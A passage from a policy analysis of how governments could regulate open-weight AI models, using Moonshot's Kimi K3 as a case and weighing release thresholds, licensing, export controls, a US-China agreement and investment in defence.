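Moonshot would have to test the model, reduce its risks and appoint a representative in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million. The Commission might struggle to collect the money if Moonshot had no assets in Europe. The Commission could put more pressure on the company by restricting its sales to European customers.

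California's law would not apply to Moonshot if the compute used in its largest training run was anywhere near Epoch AI's estimate, which is a fifth of the state's threshold. The EU would still regulate the resulting model as a systemic risk, because the EU's threshold is a tenth of California's.

| Jurisdiction | Moonshot | Companies that host or use the model | The criminal's private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
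| EU | Safety duties and fines; possible restrictions on sales | Duties for high-risk uses, once they apply | Criminal law only |
| California | Probably no duties under the frontier AI law | No special duty for ordinary internal use | Criminal law only |
| US federal government | Outside the voluntary review; sanctions possible but not imposed by mid-November | Limits on some government purchases; possible disclosure | Criminal law only |
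| China | Service rules; registration for later models; Kimi K3's public weights outside the proposed controls | Content rules for public services in China | Criminal law only |

American sanctions would mostly affect Moonshot's business. Putting it on the Entity List would restrict the American technology it could buy, but wouldn't by itself stop anyone from downloading weights it had already published. Financial sanctions could stop a large American host from paying for a licence. They would be much harder to enforce against a person who downloads a free copy from a third party.

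China is the only one of these governments that could have stopped the release directly. Its proposed controls didn't exist in July, and they would not cover Kimi K3 now because its weights are already public. A successor of the same size would exceed the limit of 2 trillion parameters, but under the current draft Moonshot could expect an automatic licence to release it openly.

### Release conditions and licensing

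Governments could let developers publish a model's weights only if tests show that its capabilities are below a set danger level. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access based on risk, so a developer could publish a weak model freely but give only selected users access to a dangerous one. This would not restrict most open models. But governments would have to agree on the levels, and Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Testing would also cost money and delay releases, and a badly designed test could block a useful model or pass a dangerous one.

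The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models aren't inherently more dangerous and that the greater risk comes from governments favouring one kind of AI over another. This is a good argument against rules that apply to every open-weight model. It is less convincing against a rule based on capability, which could reasonably be stricter for open releases because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

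A licensing system would go further and require the government's permission before release. Officials would have time to examine the evidence, but they could also favour particular companies or delay a model for political reasons. In the United States, licensing could conflict with freedom of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

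Those protections could resemble the limits American law places on film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a refusal, and prove that the film is unprotected. If a similar rule applied to weights, a regulator would need strong evidence of danger within weeks. Such evidence would be easier to get for hacking than for biology, because hacking is quicker to test.

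Supporters of openness also worry that licensing would protect the largest closed developers from competition. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many AI companies' safety concerns are genuine, but that cheaper open models also threaten their business. Nvidia and the cloud companies have the opposite interest. Governments could reduce the influence of both groups by having independent evaluators set the tests.

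### Export controls

Export controls can apply to chips, unpublished weights or access to a closed model. Khawam argues that these controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only if they are applied at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on model exports covered some closed models' weights but excluded published ones. Chris McGuire, a former official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration isn't enforcing those controls on models.

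Extending export controls to open releases would require checking who downloads a model. An article in Just Security objects that this would destroy the main benefit of open access while doing little about domestic misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics wants governments to abandon export controls that don't work and keep a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread.

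There is also a strong practical objection to American controls on American open models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag in December would have been the same even if American companies had published no weights. According to another article in Just Security, stopping American open releases would push governments, universities and startups towards Chinese models.

This objection doesn't apply to chip controls, because they restrict what Chinese developers can train before there is a model to publish. But the controls also slow harmless research and encourage China to make its own chips.

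### International agreement

An agreement between the United States and China could cover the developers of nearly all the leading open-weight models. The two governments could agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to publish, share test results, and require a delay before developers release the weights of models that approach those capabilities. Tse and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel that sees an urgent need for shared risk thresholds.

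China's commerce ministry says it wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. That leaves room for talks on open weights, though the ministry also promises to support open-source development and the sharing of AI with poorer countries. An international ban on every capable open model would conflict with those aims. A limit on a few abilities, such as attacking critical infrastructure, would fit China's own proposed controls much better.

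Governments would find it easier to sign an agreement than to check compliance. Inspectors could download and test a published model, so a government would soon know if the other side had broken a ban on certain releases, but by then the weights would be public. Testing before release would give more protection, but would require each government to trust the other's evaluators or let outsiders examine valuable models. Earlier diplomacy hasn't come close to such an arrangement. Özcan and colleagues report that 64 signatories to a declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025 endorsed open-source AI for the public without addressing the particular problems of advanced models. The United States and Britain didn't sign the declaration.

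Advocates of openness can reply that an agreement between the two leading AI powers would leave every other country dependent on them. A hospital in a third country might lose access to a model it could run itself, while both powers kept their own models. Giving other countries a vote and limiting the agreement to specific dangerous abilities would partly answer this objection, but negotiating with more countries would take longer.

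### Investment in defence

Governments can reduce the harm from open-weight models without controlling the models. They could pay for repairs to widely used open-source software, help hospitals install updates and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. These measures also protect against attackers who use closed models or no AI. Many of them take years, and taxpayers and the companies that have to improve their security bear the costs.

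People who support open weights tend to like this approach because defenders can use the same models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) goes further and argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. A safer American model that was as good and cheap as the Chinese ones could protect ordinary users from weak safeguards and reduce dependence on China. But a criminal could still choose the more dangerous model or remove the safeguards from the safer one.

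Some of these defences, such as a duty to check DNA orders, still need enforcement, but regulators would inspect known suppliers within their own jurisdiction.
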